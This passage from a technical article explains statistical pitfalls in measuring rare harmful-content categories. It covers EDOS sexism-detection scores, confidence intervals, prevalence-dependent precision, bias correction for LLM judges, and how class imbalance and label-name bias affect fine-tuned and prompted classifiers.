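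The gap is usually much smaller. For the classifier that misses the four rarest EDOS subcategories, the two formulas give 0.623 and 0.625. But the formulas can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the F1 scores, because the other formula rewards classifiers that lean heavily towards some categories.

Readers often can't tell which formula a paper used. Opitz later examined 42 papers describing competitions in SemEval, the series that includes the EDOS task, and found that only 10 gave a formula for their metric. One team in a 2023 competition reported that it had developed its system with one macro-F1 formula and learned too late that the organisers used the other.

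### Scores from a handful of posts

With 14 condescending explanations in the EDOS test set, each post is worth 7 percentage points of recall. Suppose that a classifier finds 7 of them. Its measured recall is 50 percent, but a different set of 14 posts might well have given 35 or 65. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula for small samples, is

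$$\frac{\hat{r}+\frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the measured recall, $n$ the number of test posts in the category and $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 7 out of 14 it runs from 27 to 73 percent. For the 205 descriptive attacks, a measured recall of 50 percent has an interval of about 43 to 57.

The choice of formula matters most when a classifier finds none or all of the posts in a category. If it finds none of the 14 posts, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the recall were certainly 0. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 22 percent, so the classifier might find one in five in a larger collection. If it finds all 14, its true recall could still be as low as 78 percent by the Wilson interval.

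This uncertainty also affects macro-F1. The four rarest subcategories hold 7 percent of the sexist test posts but make up 36 percent of the eleven-way score. If a system that had found no condescending explanations correctly identified one, without any false positives, its F1 for that subcategory would rise from 0 to 0.13. Its macro-F1 would rise by 0.012, which equals the winner's lead over the runner-up in the eleven-way task.

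F1 has no equally simple interval, so researchers commonly use the bootstrap. They randomly draw thousands of new test sets from the original posts, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed. They then recalculate F1 for each set and report the range of the middle 95 percent of scores. The bootstrap fails for a category in which the classifier correctly identified no posts, because F1 is then 0 in every redrawn set too.

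Narrowing the interval for recall to 5 points either side takes about 380 posts in the category if recall is near 50 percent. At the 0.025 percent rate of violent hate in the Twitter study, a random sample would need about 1.5 million tweets to contain that many. These intervals account only for chance in which posts entered the test set. They are calculated as if the labels were correct, which is a strong assumption for a category as ambiguous as backhanded compliments.

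### Why precision falls as a category gets rarer

Because developers search for likely examples, rare categories are usually much more common in test sets than in real use. Recall doesn't depend on this directly, but precision does. Suppose that a category has prevalence $\pi$, that the classifier's recall is $r$ and that it wrongly flags a share $f$ of all other texts, its false-positive rate. In a collection of $N$ texts, it correctly flags $N\pi r$ and wrongly flags $N(1-\pi)f$. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

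$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this to a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, at several prevalences from the datasets above.

| Collection | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 98.9% |
| Sexist posts in EDOS | 24% | 96.6% |
| Hateful tweets, average of eight languages | 0.29% | 20.7% |
| Violent hateful tweets, same sample | 0.025% | 2.2% |
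| Hateful threats in prompts to OpenAI's models | 0.017% | 1.5% |

In the last row, a million prompts contain 170 hateful threats. The classifier finds 153 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless prompts. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one harmless prompt in 6,500.

The same effect appears in real data. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, prompted Llama-3-8B to detect toxic comments in a collection where 10.8 percent were toxic, and again after removing harmless comments until half were toxic. Recall was 98 percent both times, but precision rose from 28 to 76 percent. The results on the original collection imply a false-positive rate of about 30 percent. At that rate, the formula predicts a precision of 76.5 percent on the balanced set, very close to the measured 76 percent. Macro-F1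 also rose, from 63 to 84, with the same model and prompt.

A classifier's precision can fall without the classifier becoming worse. In the study of successive GPT models, people confirmed most of the sampled flags on GPT-2's text and none of those on GPT-4's. If GPT-4 wrote fewer sexist sentences, false alarms would make up a larger share of the flags even if the classifier's error rate stayed the same.

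The formula assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in real use as in the test, but they may differ. The harmless posts in EDOS are unusually hard to tell from sexist ones, because the search favoured posts that mention women or that other classifiers flagged. Ordinary posts about football scores or recipes should cause fewer false positives, so precision might fall less than it does in the table. Recall might also be lower on posts from outside the communities that EDOS covers.

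### Correcting a rate measured by an LLM judge

When an LLM judge measures how common a category is, the same arithmetic works in reverse. Here recall usually goes by its medical name, sensitivity, and specificity is the share of other texts that the judge correctly leaves unflagged, or $1-f$. The flagged share consists of correct flags and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{true rate})$$

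Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent flags 3 percent of posts, the true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3 percent, and about two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

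For a rare category, the corrected rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If specificity were 97 percent instead of 98, false alarms would account for the whole 3 percent and the corrected rate would be 0. With 99 percent specificity, it would be 2.5 percent. A one-point change in sensitivity would hardly affect it.

Researchers estimate both figures from a calibration set, texts that people and the judge have both labelled, and the estimates have errors of their own. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

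$$\frac{\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

where $q$ is the observed rate among $n$ judged texts, $\theta$ the corrected rate, $s$ the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ the numbers of calibration texts inside and outside the category. Judging more texts shrinks the first term but leaves the other two untouched. When $\theta$ is small, the last term almost vanishes, and the uncertainty comes mainly from the specificity.

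In the example above, 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration texts would give a 95 percent interval from 0 to more than 4 percent, however many posts the judge read. Using 2,000 harmless texts instead of 100 would narrow it to roughly 0.4 to 2 percent. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed labelling budget, which in this case gives about ten harmless texts for every harmful one. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but an interval of that width is little use for a category with a prevalence of 1 percent.

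Calibrating a judge isn't always worthwhile. People could instead label a random sample of texts and report the rate they find. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, and none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on the human labels, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The required accuracy is hard to reach for rare categories. In the example with a true rate of 1.3 percent, the corrected estimate has nearly three times the variance of a human-only estimate from the same number of randomly chosen texts. The judge would need a specificity of about 99.5 percent for the corrected estimate to have the lower variance.

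Prediction-powered inference combines the two approaches. Fiedler (2026) tested a version called PPI++ in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. PPI++ starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on the full collection and its rate on the calibration set. This adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse, so a useless judge leaves the human estimate roughly unchanged.

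Careful sampling can also reduce the amount of labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that measures harmful content on a platform every day. The system is more likely to sample posts that a classifier rates as risky, and it weights each post in the final estimate to correct for its chance of selection. An LLM then labels the sampled posts. The classifier affects only the sample's efficiency, so changing the platform's enforcement thresholds doesn't distort the measured trend.

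### Choosing a judge for comparisons

Developers often want to know only which of two models produces more harmful text. The equation for the observed rate shows that a judge multiplies every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. A judge with a J of 0.78 turns a true gap of 10 points into a measured gap of 7.8. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, which ranks judges identically because it equals $(J+1)/2$ for two categories.

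In one comparison, two judges classify the same 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. The first finds 63 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while the second finds 47 and raises 69. The second judge scores higher on accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, but the first has the higher Youden's J, 0.61 against 0.49. A moderator who has to act on each flag might still prefer the second judge, because 41 percent of its flags are correct, compared with 32 percent of the first judge's.

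The first judge's advantage is doubtful even for comparing models. It flags 20 percent of responses and the second flags 12 percent, and the larger share varies more from sample to sample. Relative to this noise, the two judges detect a difference between models about equally well at a prevalence of 8 percent, and the second is slightly better at 1 percent. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, in which choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for macro-F1 and 62 percent for F1. These simulations are weak evidence about choosing between good judges for a very rare category, because the judges' error rates were drawn at random between 0 and 1, which made half of the judges worse than guessing, and the models' violation rates ranged from 1 to 50 percent.

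### When error rates change between datasets

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the category becomes more or less common, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) contrasts that assumption with the one behind other methods, which assume that the share of posts with a given score or flag that truly belong to the category stays the same. For example, if a third of flagged posts were truly sexist last year, these methods assume that a third are this year.

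The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose the judge from the earlier example flags 6 percent of posts this year, up from 3 percent. If its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the true rate has risen from 1.3 to 5.1 percent. If flagged and unflagged posts are each as likely to be sexist as before, it has risen only to 2.3 percent. Wu and Resnick explain that, when wrong, the first assumption exaggerates changes and can push an estimate to 0 or 100 percent, while the second understates them. A more accurate classifier reduces the error in either case. Wu and Resnick used Perspective, with human labels from August 2021, to estimate the share of toxic comments on news topics in 2022. They found the highest rate on YouTube (12.9 percent), followed by Twitter (9.4 percent) and Reddit (7.8 percent). The estimates for each platform and week varied with the method.

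Neither assumption is safe if the harmless texts change. During a political row about sexism, people post more counter-speech, which classifiers often mistake for sexism. The judge's specificity then falls, and a correction based on the old specificity would count the extra false alarms as sexism.

Fiedler found that such a shift can reverse a comparison. Two judges graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers. Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95 percent interval from 19 to 49. With separate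 error rates for each model, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

On mathematics questions, the judges' J was similar for both models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the two were practically level. So a similar J doesn't guarantee a sound comparison. The benchmark contains exam answers rather than harmful text, but the same risk arises when a judge of sexism is used to compare different kinds of writing. For example, correcting the rates of sexism in British parliamentary speeches with one sensitivity and one specificity would assume that Claude recognises sexism equally well in speeches from 1809 and 2004.

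Fiedler recommends that every study using an LLM judge state whether its rates are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used and which texts they came from. Each study should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, separately for each model compared. If J is low or clearly differs between the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

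## How skewed training labels lead a classifier to miss rare categories

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct category $y_i$ of text $x_i$, the loss over $N$ training texts is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x_i) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,L_k$$

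where $n_k$ is the number of texts in category $k$ and $L_k$ is their average loss. Every text counts equally, so each category counts in proportion to its size. In the eleven-way EDOS task, which includes only sexist posts, the 717 descriptive attacks carry 21 percent of the weight and the 47 condescending explanations carry 1.4 percent. Lowering the average loss on descriptive attacks by a small amount helps as much as lowering it by fifteen times that amount on condescending explanations.

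The model also learns how common each category is. A classification head has a bias $b_k$ for each category, a number that it adds to the category's score whatever the text. The slope of the loss with respect to this bias is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(k \mid x_i) - \frac{n_k}{N}$$

which is the average probability that the model gives to the category minus the category's share of the training data. Training pushes this difference towards zero. An untrained head gives each of the eleven subcategories a probability of about 9 percent, so the first steps raise the bias for descriptive attacks towards 21 percent and lower the one for condescending explanations towards 1.4 percent. The model can make this adjustment before it has learned anything about what the posts contain.

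### A worked example with EDOS counts

Bayes' rule shows how the training shares affect the label of a single post. The probability of category $k$ given the text $x$ is

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid k)\,n_k}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,n_j}$$

where $P(x \mid k)$ is the probability of seeing such a text within category $k$. Suppose that only two subcategories are plausible for a post, and that its wording is five times as likely in a condescending explanation as in a descriptive attack. The probability that it is a condescending explanation is then

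$$\frac{5 \times 47}{5 \times 47 + 1 \times 717} = \frac{235}{952} \approx 0.25$$

so a classifier that picks the most probable label will call it a descriptive attack. For the rare label to win, the wording would have to be more than fifteen times as likely in a condescending explanation. If the two subcategories had equal numbers of training posts, the same post would have an 83 percent chance of being a condescending explanation.

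Choosing the more common label is correct if the aim is overall accuracy and the categories are as common in use as they were in training. For example, if a phrase occurs in half of the condescending explanations and a tenth of the descriptive attacks, it appears in about 24 condescending explanations and 72 descriptive attacks in the training set. A classifier that labels all 96 as descriptive attacks is right three times out of four.

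The same choice is a mistake if the rare category matters more than its share suggests. Labelling those 96 posts as condescending explanations would raise recall for that subcategory by 50 percentage points and lower recall for descriptive attacks by only 10, so balanced accuracy would improve. An operator may also consider a missed threat much worse than a mislabelled insult. Training with cross-entropy reflects neither preference unless the developer corrects for each category's share of the training data, for instance with class weights or logit adjustment.

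A classifier can also flag too many posts, or too few, when a category's share of posts in use differs from its share in training. In EDOS, for example, 24 percent of posts are sexist. If a well-calibrated classifier trained on EDOS gives a post a 50 percent chance of being sexist, the real chance on a platform where 1 percent of posts are sexist would be about 3 percent, assuming that sexist and non-sexist posts are worded as they are in EDOS.

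### The order in which a model learns

Neural networks also tend to learn common categories sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network to recognise four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. The network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. In a simplified mathematical model, rare categories take about $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn, where $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples. For descriptive attacks and condescending explanations, $R$ is about 15, so the rarer category would take about four times as long.

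Networks usually learn to classify the training examples from rare categories if training continues. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that accuracy on these examples typically fell to 0 percent early in training, then rose until the networks fitted nearly all the training data. Skew had little effect on a few of the datasets. A developer who stops training early may therefore get a classifier that has barely learned the rare categories.

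The delay depends on the training algorithm. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy problem in which each category has its own parameter. At each step, plain gradient descent multiplies the error for category $k$ by $1-\alpha\pi_k$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi_k$ is the category's share of the data. With a step size of 1 and the EDOS shares, the error for descriptive attacks would halve in about 3 steps and the error for condescending explanations in about 50.

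Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels $\pi_k$. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the next word, Adam made progress on words of all frequencies, while plain gradient descent made little or no progress on rare ones. Slow learning is therefore probably a smaller problem for LLM classifiers than the digit experiment suggests. But Adam minimises the same loss, so it doesn't remove the preference for common labels that follows from Bayes' rule.

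### Few examples cover few phrasings

A model that fits all its training posts can still fail on new ones. Suppose that 2 percent of condescending explanations use a particular phrase. The chance that none of the 47 training posts contains it is $0.98^{47}$, or 39 percent, compared with less than one in a million if there were 717 posts. If the phrase is missing, the classifier has to recognise it from its similarity to other phrases, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

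Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, analyse this effect mathematically. They represent each example as a vector, the sum of a typical vector $\mu_k$ for its category and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The average of a category's $n_k$ training examples then has an expected squared length of

$$\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n_k}$$

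The first term is the signal that distinguishes the category, and the second is noise from the individual examples. With the EDOS counts, the noise term would be fifteen times as large for condescending explanations as for descriptive attacks. Mor and Carmon find that when a classifier with many parameters fits all its training data, noise from the common categories' examples comes to dominate the weights for a rare category. A distinctive category has a large first term and needs fewer examples, which may explain why some rare categories are easy to learn. The analysis covers linear classifiers and its tests used images, so it describes a possible mechanism in text classifiers but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

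Baselines from the EDOS competition fit this explanation. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3-base with and without first training it further on two million unlabelled posts from Gab and Reddit. The extra pretraining left macro-F1 unchanged at 0.82 on the binary task, but raised it from 0.48 to 0.59 on the four-category task and from 0.15 to 0.32 on the eleven-category task. The labels and their skew were the same in both cases. The unlabelled posts probably helped most where the labelled ones covered the fewest phrasings. The benefit varied between models, as DistilBERT, a smaller model, gained only 0.02 on the eleven-category task and lost 0.02 on the four-category task.

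### Surface words

With few examples, a classifier can also mistake an accidental pattern for a meaningful one. If 100 neutral words each occur in 1 percent of posts, whatever the category, about eight of them will appear by chance in at least two of the 47 condescending explanations, which is more than four times their true rate. Among 717 posts, a neutral word would almost never exceed its true rate by that much.

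A text classifier can learn a strong shortcut from only a few examples of such patterns. For *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), researchers trained a model to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, after tying some actors' names to one of the two labels in 0.3 percent of the training reviews. The model correctly labelled 84 percent of positive test reviews in their original form, but only 54 percent when the researchers inserted a name tied to negative reviews. Inserting a name tied to positive reviews lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent. The two labels were not a common and a rare category, so the experiment does not show how such shortcuts affect rare categories.

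Some errors in EDOS seem to come from relying on familiar words. All ten leading systems wrongly labelled some posts as not sexist, including posts with slang or uncommon gendered insults and posts with explicit content phrased as a question. In the eleven-way task, the leading systems often confused aggressive attacks with the casual use of slurs. Both contain the same slurs but differ in whether the writer aims them at women.

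In HatEval, a 2019 competition on hate speech against women and immigrants, false alarms made up 89 percent of the top three systems' errors, compared with only 38 percent of the errors shared by the ten leading EDOS systems. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to subtle posts in EDOS that may share neither form nor keywords with explicit sexism.

### Scores on EDOS since 2023

Most 2023 entrants did poorly on the eleven-way EDOS task, where the median macro-F1 of the 63 ranked systems was 0.42. Later systems have improved on the winners, though by only a point on the four-category task. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) reached 0.92 on the binary task and 0.74 on four categories by passing a small fine-tuned model's uncertain cases to larger prompted models. Khan and colleagues reached 0.60 on eleven categories, partly by training on texts written by a language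 model.

| System | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| DistilBERT | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, further pretrained | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Median 2023 entry | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Best 2023 entry | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Best later score | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

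DeBERTa's score of 0.15 is roughly what a classifier would get with an F1 of 0.55 on three subcategories and 0 on the other eight. The skewed labels alone don't explain this, because DistilBERT scored nearly twice as high with the same labels. *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth, 2023) reports 0.43 on the smaller development set for a DeBERTa-v3 classifier without further pretraining, and a lower score with focal loss, a training loss meant for skewed data. The baseline may have scored low partly because training stopped before the model had learned the rarer subcategories.

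### Is rarity or overlap to blame?

Bayes' rule suggests that rarity harms classification most where categories overlap. If a post's wording were 1,000 times as likely in a condescending explanation as in a descriptive attack, the rare label, condescending explanation, would have a probability of 98.5 percent despite the skew. The categories' shares of the training data decide the label only when the wording fits both fairly well. *A Meta-heuristic Approach to Estimate and Explain Classifier Uncertainty* (2023) cites studies with similar findings, some of which suggest that overlap affects classifiers more than skew does and that skew adds more difficulty when overlap is high.

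The binary EDOS task is one test of this effect. Its only labels are "sexist" and "not sexist", so a classifier can't mislabel a threat as a more common type of sexism, but it may still have seen too few threats to recognise a new one. The table compares the sexist posts that all ten leading systems missed with the number of posts in each category.

| Category | Sexist training posts | Share of sexist test posts | Share of posts missed by all ten | Approximate miss rate |
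|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 310 | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| Prejudiced discussion | 333 | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Animosity | 1,165 | 34% | 41% | 12% |
| Derogation | 1,590 | 47% | 34% | 7% |

Threats and prejudiced discussion, which includes posts that deny or excuse discrimination, were about equally rare in training, but the systems missed a larger share of prejudiced discussion. They also missed animosity slightly more often than threats, although animosity had nearly four times as many training examples. The systems missed only about 9 threats and 16 posts of prejudiced discussion, so chance could explain some of the gap between those two categories.

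The four-category task gives a similar result. Threats were the category the ten leading systems least often mislabelled and least often assigned by mistake. The systems often confused the two largest categories, animosity and derogation, with each other, and often labelled prejudiced discussion as one of the two.

Skewed labels and similarity between categories both appear to cause errors in the eleven-way task. When systems mislabeled a post, they most often chose the largest subcategory, descriptive attacks, and least often chose the smallest, condescending explanations, as expected from skewed labels. But they also confused descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes, which make similar claims about women. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes are hard to separate in their data.

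Alajmi and Pergola's F1 scores for individual subcategories help a little. The scores are for their small model, Llama-3.2-3B, before it passes any cases to larger models. Its training already gave rare categories extra weight to compensate for the skew. The table also includes Khan and colleagues' figures for how often the three annotators agreed on a test post's subcategory.

| Subcategory | Training posts | Unanimous test labels | F1 |
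|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive attacks | 717 | 17.6% | 0.57 |
| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 673 | 16.7% | 0.54 |
| Casual use of slurs | 637 | 33% | 0.70 |
| Gender stereotypes | 417 | 7.6% | 0.56 |
| Supporting systemic discrimination | 258 | 12.3% | 0.24 |
| Incitement of harm | 254 | 19.2% | 0.63 |
| Dehumanising attacks and objectification | 200 | 17.5% | 0.43 |
| Supporting mistreatment of individual women | 75 | 4.8% | 0.41 |
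| Backhanded compliments | 64 | 0% | 0.23 |
| Threats of harm | 56 | 0% | 0.22 |
| Condescending explanations | 47 | 0% | 0.10 |

The three rarest subcategories have the three lowest F1 scores, and the rank correlation between number of training posts and F1 is about 0.8. But the correlation between annotator agreement and F1 is about 0.9. With only eleven subcategories, the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 means little, and the rarest subcategories are also those on which annotators never agreed unanimously. We therefore can't use these figures to separate the effect of having few training posts from the effect of low annotator agreement.

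The subcategories incitement of harm and support for systemic discrimination are nearly equal in size, with 254 and 258 training posts and 73 test posts each, but their F1 scores are 0.63 and 0.24. Something other than the number of examples must explain that gap. Incitement is probably easier to recognise from its wording, while a post that defends discrimination can resemble a stereotype or a general attack on women.

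Other results in the same study are mixed. When larger models debated the uncertain cases, F1 rose to 0.97 for backhanded compliments and 0.93 for condescending explanations, without any new training posts. If this holds up, scarce training examples were a bigger obstacle in these two subcategories than unclear definitions. But the result needs replication, because the scores imply that the system found all 18 backhanded compliments and all 14 condescending explanations in the test set, although the trained annotators had not been unanimous on any of them. F1 for threats of harm, which are about as rare, rose only from 0.22 to at most 0.30, and it fell for both subcategories of prejudiced discussion.

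Alajmi and Pergola also gave the eleven-way task to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning on EDOS. Its macro-F1 was 0.34. The skew of the EDOS training labels can't have caused its errors, though a better prompt might have avoided some of them.

### Changing the number of examples

A cleaner test would change the number of examples and keep the categories the same. *Taxonomy of Comprehensive Safety for Clinical Agents* (2025) describes such a test, using queries to medical assistants that annotators had sorted into 21 safety categories. Researchers fine-tuned five versions of BERT, an older language model, on a balanced set with 500 queries per category and on a set that kept the natural skew. Accuracy and macro-F1 were largely the same for both sets, although the researchers had expected the balanced set to give better results. Doubling the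 skewed set to 21,000 queries improved the results substantially.

This suggests that the number of examples in each category can matter more than its share of the data. Balancing a dataset of fixed size gives rare categories more examples and common ones fewer, so the gains and losses may have cancelled out. The result may not apply to much rarer categories, because even the smallest category in the full dataset had about 500 queries, roughly ten times as many as the smallest subcategory of EDOS.

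*PerSoMed* (2026), a study of Persian social media posts, reports a large benefit from balancing the data. Its best Persian model, TookaBERT-Large, had an F1 of 0.86 on the original version and 0.96 on the balanced one. But the researchers tested the models on the same version they trained them on, so the balanced test may simply have been easier.

In *AdamR at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Rydelek, Dementieva and Groh (2023) describe adding real examples to the rarest categories in the EDOS competition, threats and prejudiced discussion. They searched the English posts in the EXIST dataset for texts similar to the EDOS examples of each. The additions raised the share of threats in the training set from 9 to 15 percent and the share of prejudiced discussion from 10 to 20 percent. On the four-category task, macro-F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for RoBERTa, another BERT-style model, and stayed at 0.60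 for BERTweet, a model trained on tweets. A similar addition also lowered scores on eleven subcategories. EXIST has different annotators and category definitions, so the new posts may have blurred the categories.

Balancing the training data for the binary task had an effect closer to what Bayes' rule predicts. Rydelek and colleagues compared an enlarged training set in which 35 percent of posts were sexist with a smaller version in which half were. Averaged over two models, recall for sexist posts rose from 0.765 to 0.79 and precision fell from 0.795 to 0.775, so F1 hardly changed. The gain in recall is about three posts in the 500-post validation set.

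A developer could use EDOS to test the effect of scarcity more directly by cutting descriptive attacks to 47 training posts and leaving their definition, annotators and test posts unchanged. If F1 for descriptive attacks then fell to the level of condescending explanations, scarcity would be enough to explain the latter's low score. If it stayed well above that level, overlap between categories would be the more likely cause.

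## Uneven performance in prompted LLMs and LLM judges

A prompted classifier isn't fine-tuned on labelled posts, so it hasn't learned how common each label is in a particular dataset. It can still favour some label names or positions regardless of the text, which is called prompt label bias. This bias arises because the model classifies a post by predicting the next token. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the prompt, and the most probable label name becomes its answer. Anything that raises the probability of a label name, even something unrelated to the post, therefore makes the model more likely to choose that category.

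### Label names

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 strongly favoured some labels over others when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally common topics. It chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". How often it chose a label correlated at 0.67 with how common the label's name is in ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model favours words that were common in its pretraining text.

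Word frequency doesn't fully explain why models favor some labels over others. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Two write text from left to right, as most chatbots do, and three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. The researchers split the examples in each prompt as evenly as possible between two labels. In one set of tests, they kept the same film reviews as examples and changed only the words that stood for "positive" and "negative". All five models used "strong" and "weak" about equally often, but when the labels were "kind" and "cruel", four of the five answered "kind" for at least 99 percent of the reviews.

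Labels for harmful content can fail in the same way. With the labels "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3.5-9B and one of the diffusion models answered "unsafe" at least 97 percent of the time, however the researchers arranged the examples. Qwen3.5-9B didn't have this problem with "clean" and "toxic", but another diffusion model labeled every text "clean". A developer therefore can't assume that labels that worked for one model will work for another. Half of the test texts belonged to each label, so a model that always gave the same answer still scored about 50 percent and could be mistaken for a weak classifier when it was ignoring the text.

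In 14 of the cases where a model settled on one label, one of the two label words was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, but the model settled on the more common word in only seven of these. The model's preference when the prompt contained no examples and no text was a better predictor, matching the direction of the failure in 28 of 37 cases.

The length of a label's name matters too. If a name consists of several tokens, its probability is the product of theirs:

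$$P(\text{label} \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the text and $t_1, \ldots, t_n$ are the tokens of the name. Suppose that "threat" is one token with a probability of 0.10, and that "backhanded compliment" is four tokens with probabilities of 0.15, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The longer name starts with a likelier token, but its product is 0.097, so "threat" wins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, show that averaging over the tokens isn't enough to fix this. The geometric mean for "backhanded compliment" is 0.56, because the later tokens are easy to guess once the first is there, and the longer name now wins by far too much.

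The category names in EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism, vary a lot in length. *Mario at EXIST 2025* (2025) lists five for tweets, ranging from "objectification" to "misogyny and non-sexual violence". A classifier that compares the probabilities of the full names would be biased against the longer ones.

The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. In EXIST 2026, which uses 5,037 memes, a meme counts as sexist if it depicts a sexist situation, even to condemn it. A further task then separates memes that promote sexism from those that criticise it (*AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, 2026). In EDOS, by contrast, counter-speech can be labelled not sexist. A model asked only "Is this sexist?" can't follow both definitions. This mismatch may explain part of GPT-5.2's low score on the eleven EDOS subcategories in the test by Alajmi and Pergola. Scores for current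 prompted models on each EXIST category are hard to find, so it isn't clear whether they have the same trouble there.

### Examples in the prompt

Developers often add a few labelled examples to the prompt, and these introduce further biases. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was more likely to predict labels that appeared often among the examples or near the end. In one test, three quarters of the examples were positive but the last one was negative, and the model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. Reordering four examples could raise the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54 to 93 percent.

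*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) later found that skewed labels affected prompted models much less than models fine-tuned on the same examples. The performance of the fine-tuned models fell by up to 15 percent as the skew grew, and the prompted models did better at medium and high skew. A developer can also choose the mix of labels in a prompt, for example by including three condescending explanations and three descriptive attacks, even though the EDOS training set has fifteen times as many descriptive attacks. However, a balanced prompt does not guarantee good performance, since all of Guo and Yuan's models failed on some label pairs with balanced examples.

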